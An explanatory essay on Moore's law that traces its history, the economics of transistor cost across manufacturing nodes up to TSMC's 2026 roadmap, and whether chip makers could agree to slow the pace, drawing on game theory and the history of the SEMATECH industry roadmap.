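# Moore's Law and Whether the Chip Industry Could Slow It by Agreement

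## What does Moore's law say, and how fast has it run?

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran the research laboratory of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, first made the forecast in 1965, when he predicted a doubling every year. In 1975, by then at Intel, which he had co-founded, he lengthened the interval to two years. His friend Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology coined the name, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

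A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a complete electronic circuit. Most of its components today are transistors, which work as switches. Nothing in physics requires the number of components on a chip to double on a timetable. The economist Kenneth Flamm makes this point in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), a history of chip prices, noting that firms came to expect the trend and planned their products around it. If people's decisions kept up the pace, perhaps chip makers, their investors or governments could also decide to slow it. To judge whether they could, we need to know what has been doubling, how quickly, and what a slower rate would mean.

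### The forecast of 1965

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that at any given time there is one number of components per chip at which each component costs least. For simple circuits, the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of components, because more of them share the cost of the silicon and its package. But one bad component can ruin a whole chip, so a larger share of chips is scrapped as components are added. Past a certain number, this loss outweighs the saving and the cost per component rises again.

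By 1965, ordinary integrated circuits had yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those of individual devices. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that in the early 1960s many of his potential customers had expected low yields to make integrated circuits unworkable. Factories then made single transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent, and if each of eight transistors on a circuit has a 20 percent chance of working, the whole circuit works fewer than three times in a million. The sceptics misunderstood how defects behave in practice.

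As manufacturing improved, the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component rose. It was about ten in 1962, according to Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995), and 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. This number had roughly doubled every year, so he extended the trend for another decade and projected 65,000 components in 1975. (Doubling 64 ten times gives 65,536.) He had little evidence for the trend. The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

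The first version of Moore's law concerned the number of components on the most economical chip, which is smaller than the largest number anyone could fit. It did not depend on making components smaller. Moore calculated that existing methods could already pack a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counted nine doublings in the ten years of the forecast, one fewer than Moore predicted.

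### The revision of 1975, and the "18 months"

Ten years later, Moore (1975) analysed the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Doubling every year would have raised complexity about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines, down from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, had raised density about 32-fold. Together, these explain a 640-fold increase, which leaves a factor of roughly 100. Moore attributed the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he mostly meant that designers had removed wasted space, such as the structures that isolated components from each other.

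Larger chips and finer lines account for a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, and cleverness for nearly seven. Moore thought cleverness was almost exhausted. The densest design he knew, a type of memory called the charge-coupled device, had hardly any empty space left, and he allowed for at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, which had supplied nearly half the doublings, the rate would roughly halve, which is where the two-year interval comes from.

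Moore expected the annual doubling to continue until about 1980, because Intel had more charge-coupled memories on the way. But alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out the bits stored in these memories, which he later called "a disaster", and the doubling slowed straight away.

The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, did not come from Moore. Flamm traces it to DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, whose successive generations held four times as many bits and arrived every three years. That rate equals a doubling every 18 months, which is also halfway between Moore's two forecasts. In remarks quoted by The Chip Letter, Moore instead credits Intel's Dave House with reasoning that if components doubled every two years and transistors also got faster, computer performance would double every 18 months. House's figure described performance, but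 it became attached to Moore's forecast of component counts.

### What a node is, and what a transistor costs

From the 1970s onward, the industry advanced through generations of manufacturing technology called technology nodes. Each node brought new equipment for lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, along with new materials and other tools to go with it. The smallest feature traditionally shrank by about 30 percent with each node. A transistor with 0.7 times the length and width covers 0.49 times the area, so the same silicon holds about twice as many. The time between nodes is called the node cycle.

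A doubling of components says nothing by itself about money. Flamm remarks that the chip with all those extra components could in principle be the size of a pizza, at a higher cost for each one. The link to cost is an identity, which Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, gives in this form:

**cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of good silicon) × (area of silicon ÷ number of transistors)**

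A new node halves the area each transistor takes up. The price of processing a given area held surprisingly steady for decades. Moore liked to describe the business as real estate, at about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in it. Each generation of equipment cost more, but better yields and occasional moves to larger wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) brought the cost per area back down.

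Suppose the cost per area stays constant. With a three-year node cycle, the cost of a transistor halves every three years, a fall of 21 percent a year. With a two-year cycle it falls 29 percent a year. The annual rates look fairly close together, but they compound:

| Years from start | Transistor cost, three-year cycle | Transistor cost, two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
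| 12 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 18 | 1/64 | 1/512 |

After twelve years, a transistor on the slower path costs four times as much as one on the faster path. The slower path reaches 1/64 of the starting cost in year 18, six years late, and the delay grows by another year with each further halving. If a single node came a year late and the two-year cycle then resumed, every later node would also be a year late, but the delay would not grow. A lasting slowdown therefore requires a longer cycle over many nodes.

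The example leaves out cleverness, which contributed less after 1975 than before but still mattered. Quality-adjusted prices, which correct for improvements in what a chip does, fell by roughly 30 percent a year between 1974 and 1995 for both DRAM and microprocessors, although nodes were arriving only every three years. Flamm explains the DRAM figure by the fact that chips quadrupled their components while growing only 1.4-fold in area, when lithography alone would have required a doubling. Three-dimensional memory cells and extra layers of wiring made up the difference. Using 1.4 instead of 2 raises the predicted fall from 21 to 30 percent a year, which matches the observed fall. Slowing the arrival of nodes would therefore slow one source of cheaper chips but leave designers free to work on the other, cleverness.

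### The record of the pace

New nodes arrived about every three years from the 1970s until the mid-1990s. The cycle then shortened to two years, during a period of stiffer competition and a new industry roadmap. In the late 1990s, quality-adjusted prices of DRAM and microprocessors fell by more than 60 percent a year. Flamm calculated that even a two-year cycle with the usual gains from ingenuity would lower prices by only about 41 percent a year. He attributed the rest of the decline to temporary causes such as swings in demand.

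Intel then kept to two years per node until 2014, and it later showed investors how the cost of a transistor had changed over that period. The figures below are Flamm's readings from Intel's 2015 chart, with the cost at the 130-nanometre node set to 1.

| Year | Intel node | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
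| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

This is the same span as in the worked example, six nodes in twelve years, but a transistor in 2014 still cost about a ninth of what it had in 2002, not 1/64. Even the idealised three-year path would have cut the cost further. Wiring had grown more complicated, so at most nodes the area per transistor shrank by 38 percent instead of 50. Processing costs also rose, because the industry had last changed wafer size around 2002 and the next size, which Intel had expected at 22 nanometres, never came. Flamm finds the data a little too smooth, since the shrinkage is identical for five nodes running, and suspects that Intel plotted a trend instead of measured averages. Even so, the table shows that Intel met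 every date while costs fell about 17 percent a year instead of 29.

Firms that buy their chips from foundries, the factories that make other companies' designs, fared worse. Several complained publicly that transistors at the 20- and 22-nanometre nodes cost more than before. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nanometres from 2011 to 2016. Some of the cost charts that circulated at the time probably included the fixed cost of designing a chip, so they may overstate any rise in manufacturing cost. Designing an advanced system chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. But a marketing director at Samsung's foundry business said in 2015 that cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nanometres, and a seller has little reason to invent a cost increase.

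Memory prices also suggest a slowdown. The Bank of Korea's index of export contract prices for DRAM fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose about 2 percent a year until 2016. Five years is a short period in a business as cyclical as memory, but flash memory prices also fell much more slowly than before.

Until about 2004, smaller transistors also switched faster, and chip makers raised clock rates with each node. Then the heat became unmanageable and clock rates stalled. On standard tests of integer arithmetic, Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58 percent a year in the late 1990s, by a third a year in the early 2000s and by 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016.

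The two-year cycle ended with the 14-nanometre node in 2014. Intel's next node slipped to late 2019 at the earliest, about five years later.

### How things stand in late 2026

TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry, began volume production of its 2-nanometre node, N2, in the fourth quarter of 2025, and N2 supplied 8 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Its next full node, A14, is due to enter risk production, the trial runs before full-scale output, in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*). In November TSMC released a near-final design kit that lets customers start designing A14 chips (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). Samsung started making 2-nanometre chips in 2025 and plans its 1.4-nanometre node for 2029 (권, 2026, *TSMC,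 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*). These dates put full nodes two to three years apart at TSMC and about four years apart at Samsung.

TSMC's new nodes arrive about as often as nodes did in the 1980s, but each one now raises transistor density by much less. A14 will fit about 1.2 times as many transistors into a given area as N2, or 1.23 times for logic circuits alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). A traditional node doubled the number. At 1.2 times per node, density takes almost four nodes, or around a decade, to double.

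Node names hide this because they no longer describe a real dimension. For about two decades they have continued down the old scale while the features on the chip shrank more slowly. "A14", for example, stands for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres, which is 0.7 times 2 nanometres, the ratio that used to mean half the area. A "5-nanometre" chip need not have any feature that measures 5 nanometres. In an example that The Chip Letter takes from the industry's own planning documents, neighbouring transistor gates on such a chip sit 48 nanometres apart and neighbouring wires 36.

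Counting process names is also misleading because there are now more of them. TSMC releases a new process for phones and other consumer devices every year and one for data centres every two years, so a count of launches would make this the fastest period in the industry's history. But some of these processes improve only slightly on earlier ones. TSMC (2026) announced that A13, due in 2029, will take up 6 percent less area than A14. That means shrinking every dimension by about 3 percent, a tenth of the traditional step. N2U, due in 2028, will increase logic density by 2 to 3 percent.

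TSMC's announcements of these nodes give density, speed and power but not cost, so they don't show whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Flamm's identity gives the break-even point. With 1.2 times the density, each transistor uses 17 percent less silicon, so its cost falls only if the cost of processing a given area rises by less than 20 percent. In Intel's figures, the cost per area rose by 9 to 18 percent per node between 2004 and 2012, and by 29 percent at 14 nanometres. A rise of 15 percent would make an A14 transistor about 4 percent cheaper than an N2 transistor, while a rise of 29 percent would make it 7 or 8 percent more expensive. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that TSMC's gross margin slipped in the third quarter of 2026 as N2 shipments grew. This is weak evidence about transistor cost, because yields on a young process are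 usually still improving and the company's foreign factories, which cost more to run, also lower the margin.

Even if processing cost did not rise, the shrink from N2 to A14 would cut the cost of a transistor by only 6 to 8 percent a year. Stretching the node cycle by half, as from two years to three in the worked example, once slowed the annual fall from 29 percent to 21. Today the same proportional stretch would slow it from about 7 percent to about 5. Much of the benefit of a new node to buyers is now lower power consumption. TSMC says A14 will use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed, and a slower cycle would hold back those gains too.

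Component counts can also keep rising through larger chips, a route Moore listed in 1975. TSMC already joins several pieces of silicon in one package with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. For 2028 it plans a package with 14 times that area, with room for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. This puts more transistors in a product without making each one cheaper, which helps explain how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could call Moore's law dead in September 2022, the same month that Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, called it "alive and well". Huang had the better case on cost per transistor, which is the measure closer to Moore's original argument.

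### Pace and capacity

The pace of chip improvement, meaning how fast new nodes arrive and transistor cost falls, is separate from capacity, meaning how many chips of a given generation the industry can make. News reports about chip makers "expanding" or "racing" often conflate the two. TSMC expects to double its yearly output of N2 chips in 2027, which requires more factories and machines but no new node. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from the company's October earnings call that it is also adding another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. By then 3 nanometres will be a generation behind N2, and A14 will be due the same year. If TSMC delayed A14 until 2030, the Tainan factory could still open on time and the world's supply of advanced chips would keep growing. A shortage of factory space could also limit the number of N2 chips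 without delaying A14.

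## Why did competing firms keep to a schedule that nobody enforced?

Before 1992 no organisation told chip makers when the next node was due, and a firm could have spent five years on one without breaking a law or a contract. Yet from the 1970s to the mid-1990s a new node arrived about every three years, and firms that competed on price and quality moved to it at roughly the same time. Scholars disagree about why, and the explanation affects how the industry could slow down. If a shared belief kept up the pace, changing that belief could be enough, but if rivalry kept it up, each firm would need some assurance that the others would slow down too.

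### A forecast that comes true because people act on it

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that patterns of technological development persist partly because engineers expect them to persist and plan accordingly. He was applying the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that comes true because people act on it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and the bank fails. Some economists had described technologies as following a "natural trajectory", which suggests that a line of development, once begun, continues on its own.

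MacKenzie's most detailed evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in that business broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he began by deciding it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect components about four times as fast. He made up the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors in parallel.

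The forecast also held designers back. A more ambitious machine would have been more likely to fail and more expensive, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Designers and their financiers used the expected rate of progress to judge how ambitious a machine could realistically be. A shared forecast of slower progress might therefore restrain an industry, just as a forecast of fast progress spurs it on.

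MacKenzie found the same mechanism in trends that some of the people involved disliked. Some critics of accurate nuclear missiles feared that accuracy would make a first strike more attractive. But they often felt unable to oppose it, because they assumed it was inevitable and arms control could not stop it. Their failure to oppose it helped make it possible. MacKenzie concluded that a technological trend is an institution, which lasts because people build their routines and interests around its continuation. He did not think belief alone was enough. Many confident predictions about technology fail, some because they are physically impossible.

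Moore agreed that his forecast had partly fulfilled itself. He told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview for Scientific American, that firms made the effort needed to "stay on that curve to remain competitive". But the reason he gave was competition, which can drive a firm whether or not it believes any forecast about technology.

### Keeping up with rivals

Flamm argues that competition kept firms on schedule. He suggests that Moore's law worked through the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Firms believed something close to Moore's forecast and set their technical plans by it because they expected their rivals to do the same. Flamm doubts that this timetable would have earned a firm the most profit if its rivals had been slower.

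Each firm kept to the schedule because it expected its competitors to do the same. A memory maker expects its competitors to have the next generation ready in three years and will lose sales if it is late, so it spends enough to be ready on time. Its competitors see it arrive on schedule, which confirms their own expectation, and they plan the next generation in the same way, even if none of the firms likes the pace.

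The historian Cyrus Mody writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that even the chief executives of chip makers are largely locked into the trend because they believe their competitors and collaborators are. Collaborators matter because the many steps in chip making depend on each other. A change to one step affects the firms that supply tools and materials for the steps before and after it, so everyone has to plan long before a new generation of chips exists.

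In the DRAM business, falling behind could be expensive. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, and the cost of making them falls quickly as output grows. The first firm to reach volume production can cut its price as its costs come down. A latecomer starts with high costs and has to sell at a price that has already fallen.

American firms learned this at the end of the 1970s with the 64K DRAM, a chip that stored about 64,000 bits. Most of them tried to introduce techniques that would also serve the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms instead improved and enlarged their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years ahead. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

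In earlier years the same delays would probably have postponed the whole generation, because few firms could make such a chip and customers had to wait if they all ran late. Once a second group of producers was working with different methods, either group could benefit when the other was late. This fits Flamm's account well, although the American firms were late because they had attempted too much at once, not because they had chosen a slower pace. The market therefore discouraged firms from attempting too much as well as from moving too slowly.

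### Moore's law as Intel's tool

The historian Christophe Lécuyer puts more weight on Moore's own aims. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), which draws on Moore's papers, speeches by Intel's Andrew Grove and interviews in the United States and Japan, he argues that Moore designed the law as a tool. It helped drive the development of products and processes, sell chips and beat competitors, first at Fairchild and then at Intel.

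Moore's account supports the point about selling. He told Gibbs that when he wrote the 1965 article, most integrated circuits had gone into expensive equipment such as Minuteman missiles, and it was far from clear that they would ever make electronics cheap. He was trying to persuade readers who doubted this, and his argument did not need a precise forecast.

Intel also had a reason to make other companies believe the forecast. It did little long-range research and, as Mody notes, prospered early on partly because it left such work to companies like IBM and RCA. It could not keep doubling the number of components unless outside suppliers developed finer lithography and better materials. According to Lécuyer, this dependence is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily. The trade magazine Bits&Chips recounts that Carver Mead took Moore's latest plots to universities,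 electronics companies and the military. Mead also showed that transistors got better as they shrank, when many people assumed the opposite. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted Moore's graphs in Science and Scientific American.

In a 2005 interview, Moore himself doubted that anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, or even paid attention to it. Papers from the time are better evidence than a recollection thirty years later, at least for what happened inside Intel. For the rest of the industry, his recollection is consistent with Lécuyer's findings.

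### Moore's band

Lécuyer found that few American firms besides Intel used Moore's law to plan before the 1990s. Japanese firms used a different rule, under which each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last and arrived three years later. Plotting the complexity of each firm's chips against time gives several rising paths instead of one line. Lécuyer calls the spread of these paths Moore's band.

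The two planning rules alone would produce a spread in component counts, since the number of components doubles every two years under Moore's rule and every 18 months under the memory rule. If two firms started level and each followed a different rule exactly, their counts would differ by a factor of two after six years and four after twelve. Counts also vary by product, because a memory chip repeats one simple cell and is easier to pack tightly than a processor, which has many specialised parts.

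Moore's graphs leave out much of this variety because he chose the most complex chips for them. They include no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later said he had trouble finding any from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), points out that most of the Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 in one of Moore's papers fell below the line by a factor of ten to a thousand. He also found that the last data point in Moore's 1975 analysis was a memory of 16,384 bits, which Moore plotted at about 32,000 components but treated in his calculation as if it had about 64,000.

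Tuomi concludes that Moore's law was never valid and never drove the industry. In his view, chip makers worked under unusual conditions in which supply determined development. Microprocessors and memories were general-purpose products, so chip makers could leave much of the cost of designing complex systems to computer makers and software developers. New uses kept creating demand for whatever the factories could produce.

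His criticism of the component counts is persuasive, but the three-year rhythm of nodes and DRAM generations still needs explaining, because it does not depend on how Moore picked the points for his graphs. Plentiful demand explains why firms could afford to keep introducing new generations, but not why they did so at about the same time.

Lécuyer's findings weaken the prophecy account more. A forecast can bring itself about only if enough people plan by it. Moore's law could have worked this way inside Intel, and perhaps among the suppliers Intel persuaded, but it cannot have set the pace of the whole industry in the 1970s and 1980s if most of the industry was not using it. Many firms surely knew of the law after Noyce's articles, but that does not mean they budgeted by it. Much of the testimony that the law set the industry's pace also dates from the 1990s or later. Schaller (1997), in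 *Moore's law*, described it as setting the pace of innovation and defining the rules of competition, but by then the industry had written the trend into a formal roadmap.

A weaker version of the prophecy account still holds. The memory rule was also a shared expectation, and the firms that planned by it competed in the product that led each new node. Moore thought that Japanese firms had learned the rule from his curve, and called this the best thing he ever did to their industry. Before that, he told Gibbs, chip technology had seemed to move in more or less random directions, which did not suit companies run from the top down. Once they understood the pattern in memories, "they could multiply by four as well as any of us." But they could have found the pattern in the memory chips on sale without ever seeing Moore's graph. Flamm's mechanism requires only that firms have expectations about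 their rivals' next product, regardless of who first identified the pattern.

### Did physics or practice set the pace?

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired, thinks people had less influence than this suggests. He argues that the trend is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock takes the opposite view. In Mody's summary, Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the industry's leading institutions in effect passed because they needed a common target.

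The blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* describes two physical benefits of smaller transistors that didn't depend on anyone believing Moore's prediction. A factory could cut more chips from each wafer, and each transistor used less power. Under a rule called Dennard scaling, after the first author of a 1974 paper, halving a transistor's area halves the power it consumes at the same frequency. Designers could use this to make a chip run cooler or faster.

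The post quotes estimates of foundry prices that show how large the first reward could be. Between the 40-nanometre node in 2009 and the 28-nanometre node in 2011, the price of a processed wafer rose 27 percent but the price per chip fell 36 percent. That reward disappeared between the 7-nanometre node in 2018 and the 5-nanometre node in 2020, when the wafer price rose 82 percent and the price per chip rose 2 percent.

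These rewards explain why firms wanted to shrink transistors, but not the timing. A firm that has just paid for a factory has good reason to use it for longer before making it obsolete. According to the post, leading firms keep to the schedule because they fear losing market share to rivals.

The pace also does not appear to have been fixed by nature, since the node cycle went from three years to two in the mid-1990s and later lengthened again. Physics may have limited how fast engineers could go, but it did not stop them from going slower. Staying near that limit was expensive. Moore said in 1997 that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, up from $1.9 billion the year before, and that the industry as a whole spent $20 to $30 billion. Companies set these budgets every year and could choose smaller ones.

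Another explanation is that the industry improved simply by producing. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

**cost per unit = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)**

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how quickly producers learn. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate, the formula gives a cost that falls by the same percentage each year, which looks like a schedule even though nobody planned one. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20 percent, for example, cost falls 20 percent a year when cumulative output doubles every year and about 11 percent a year when it doubles every two years. On this view, the pace would depend on capacity, and an industry could slow the fall in cost by making fewer chips.

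Learning of this kind does happen in chip factories, and Flamm notes that the share of good chips rises with experience on the production line. But he treats this as an effect within a generation and leaves it out of his explanation of the long-run trend. Learning helps explain why costs fall after a node arrives and why arriving first is worth so much, but it does little to explain why the next node should come after three years instead of five.

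### Two firms and two speeds

Rivalry is the best-supported explanation for the period before the roadmap, but it leaves open what a firm would have done if it had been sure its rivals would slow down. Flamm's description fits two situations, and an agreement to slow down would be much easier in one than in the other.

Suppose that two firms, A and B, each choose a fast or a slow pace. The numbers are illustrative profits in arbitrary units, with A's profit first in each cell. The first case is a prisoner's dilemma:

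| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A goes fast** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both firms earn more if both go slow than if both go fast, because they spend less on research and use their factories for longer. But if B goes slow, A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by going slow. If B goes fast, A earns 4 by going fast and 2 by going slow. A therefore earns 2 more by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and earn 4 each instead of 6. A promise to go slow would not help on its own, because each firm would gain by breaking it, even if it trusted the other to keep it.

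The second case changes only the profit from going fast against a slow rival, which falls from 8 to 5. Game theorists call this an assurance game:

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **A goes fast** | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

A now prefers to go slow if it expects B to go slow, since 6 is more than 5, but it still prefers to go fast if it expects B to go fast. The outcome is therefore stable whether both firms go slow or both go fast, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will go slow with probability *p*, going slow earns A 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, and going fast earns it 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Going slow is better for A only when *p* is above two-thirds.

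MacKenzie's account works best in a situation like the second one, where a believable forecast of slower progress could lead both firms to slow down. In the dilemma, a firm that expects its rival to slow down sees a chance to overtake it.

The history contains evidence for both the dilemma and the assurance game. When most American firms were late with the 64K DRAM, Japanese firms took most of the market, which suggests that a firm gains a lot by being fast when others are slow. The first firm to halve the size of its transistors can also charge more for a chip that costs it less to make. Both facts fit the dilemma. But a firm that races ahead alone may have to pay the full cost of developing new machines and materials, which it would otherwise share with the rest of the industry. Intel's effort to convince its suppliers suggests that it could not have kept up the pace by itself, which fits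 the assurance game. Which game better describes the firms may well change over the life of a node. Going fast alone is expensive until suppliers have developed the new tools, but once the tools are on sale, firms are much more tempted to buy them first.

### When the choice repeats

Even in the dilemma, firms that face the same choice repeatedly might keep to a slow pace. Suppose each firm goes slow as long as the other does, and goes fast permanently once it catches the other cheating. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns 6 in every period, while one that cheats earns 8 until its rival responds and 4 from then on.

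How these compare depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit received one period later. Keeping to the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if

**6 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 4δ ÷ (1 − δ)**

which simplifies to

**δ ≥ (8 − 6) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.5**

The numerator is the gain from cheating, and the denominator is how much the cheating firm's profit drops once its rival responds. With these numbers, the agreement holds only if firms value next period's profit at least half as much as today's.

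If a period lasted a year, almost any firm would pass this test. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, δ would be about 0.91. But the length of a period depends on how long a firm can cheat before its rival finds out and responds:

| Time before the rival responds | Discount factor at 10% a year | Does the slow agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91 | Yes |
| 5 years | 0.62 | Yes |
| 8 years | 0.47 | No |

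The break-even point is a little over seven years, or about five for a firm that discounts the future at 15 percent a year.

A new chip process takes years of research, and a firm can do much of that work in private. A firm that breaks an agreement to slow down earns little extra during the research, since its profit comes when the new chips go on sale. But if its rival first hears of the chips then, the rival has to begin its own development years behind, and the cheating firm keeps its lead for all of that time. A rival that learned of the research earlier could shorten the lead by starting sooner. An agreement to slow down is therefore stronger when firms can see each other's research.

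Firms that pass the test could keep to a slow pace, but passing doesn't make that likely. Having both firms go fast remains stable in the repeated game however patient they are, because a firm that slows down alone earns 2 instead of 4 for as long as its rival keeps going fast. Two firms that are already racing would therefore have to slow down together.

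## How did the industry roadmap work, and did it speed things up?

The American chip industry had a written timetable, called a roadmap, from 1992, and chip makers around the world shared one from 1998 to 2016. They drew it up with their suppliers, academics and government officials. It listed what chips should look like in each generation over the next 15 years and what engineers still had to invent to make them. Within a few years of the first edition, the time between generations fell from three years to two. If the roadmap caused this, rival chip makers have already changed the pace of Moore's law together once, by speeding it up.

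### From SEMATECH to the first roadmap

The roadmap began as a response to Japanese competition. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Moore recalled how far American factories had fallen behind by the late 1980s. They got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers through the production line, while Japanese firms got 98 percent through, according to the available figures. With the same equipment, a Japanese plant processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time. Moore thought American firms were moving to new generations as fast as possible but were weak in manufacturing.

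In 1987 an advisory board to the US Defense Department warned that this decline could threaten national security. Fourteen American chip makers formed a research consortium, SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang's study of the consortium's effects, notes that SEMATECH admitted only American companies. It turned away NEC of Japan in 1988, although NEC had a US factory.

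SEMATECH started slowly. It planned two production lines of its own, one using IBM's memory technology and one using AT&T's, but some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The consortium eventually began working with the companies that sell machines and materials to chip makers. Many were small firms with a single product, and they often lasted only as long as the demand for it. SEMATECH helped them build more reliable machines and understand what chip makers would need next.

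To do this, the chip makers first had to agree on what they would need. They had already practised between June 1987 and March 1988, when about 20 planners from the companies that would form SEMATECH led a series of workshops on topics such as lithography, etching and packaging. These workshops became the basis of SEMATECH's first five-year plan. Two insiders describe this history in *International Technology Roadmaps*: William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH in the 1990s, and Thomas Seidel, who led one of the roadmap's working groups.

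Congress set up an advisory committee on semiconductors in 1988. In April 1991, the committee and the White House science office brought together nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government to discuss a more ambitious plan, MicroTech 2000. The plan was to develop a 120-nanometre manufacturing process by 2000, ahead of existing forecasts. The participants concluded that the industry could move about one generation faster. When the report circulated, chip makers generally agreed that they could speed up, but they questioned whether it would be worth the money.

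The committee's term ended in 1992, and it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, to take over the work. The association put Moore, then chairman of Intel, in charge of a new technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, and produced the first national roadmap. It set a slower schedule than MicroTech 2000, with the 120-nanometre generation due in 2004 instead of 2000.

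### How a target became a work plan

The planners began with a table of headline targets for the chips of 1992 and the next five generations. These are some of its rows, as Spencer and Seidel give them:

| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (nm) | 500 | 350 | 250 | 180 | 120 | 100 |
| Bits per DRAM chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
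| Area of DRAM chip (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The figures continue the three-year rhythm of memory chips. Multiplying the processing cost by the chip's area and dividing by the number of bits gives about 33 cents per million bits in 1992 and 0.2 cents in 2007, assuming every chip works. That is a fall of about 29 percent a year, almost the same rate at which memory prices had fallen over the previous two decades. The first roadmap therefore projected the existing pace rather than a faster one.

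The planners revised the roadmap in 1994 and extended it to 2010. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep quadrupling the complexity of its chips every three years. But according to Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the planners extended the trend again. They called this trend Moore's law, although it was the memory makers' old rule. A group that has to agree on a single number will often settle on the past trend, because choosing any other number requires an argument that everybody accepts.

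In 1992, eleven working groups turned the headline targets into requirements for each technology. The targets for logic chips, for example, combined more gates (small circuits that carry out logical operations) with higher frequencies and lower voltages. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

**number of gates × frequency × voltage²**

If the number of gates doubles and nothing else changes, the voltage must fall by about 30 percent to keep the power the same. A target for the number of gates therefore also gave transistor designers the task of lowering the voltage. Each group wrote a draft before the workshop in Irving. There, the groups alternated between separate and joint meetings, because a choice in lithography, for instance, affected the people working on wiring and materials.

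The groups also had a cost budget, which no earlier roadmap in the industry had used as a central measure. Lithography could take up 35 percent of the processing cost, and wiring and etching another 25 percent. Processing cost $4.00 per square centimetre in 1992, so lithography's share was $1.40. If lithography kept the same share in 2007, about $1.23 would be available to print features a fifth as large. A maker of lithography machines could use these figures to estimate, 15 years ahead, what its customers would be able to pay.

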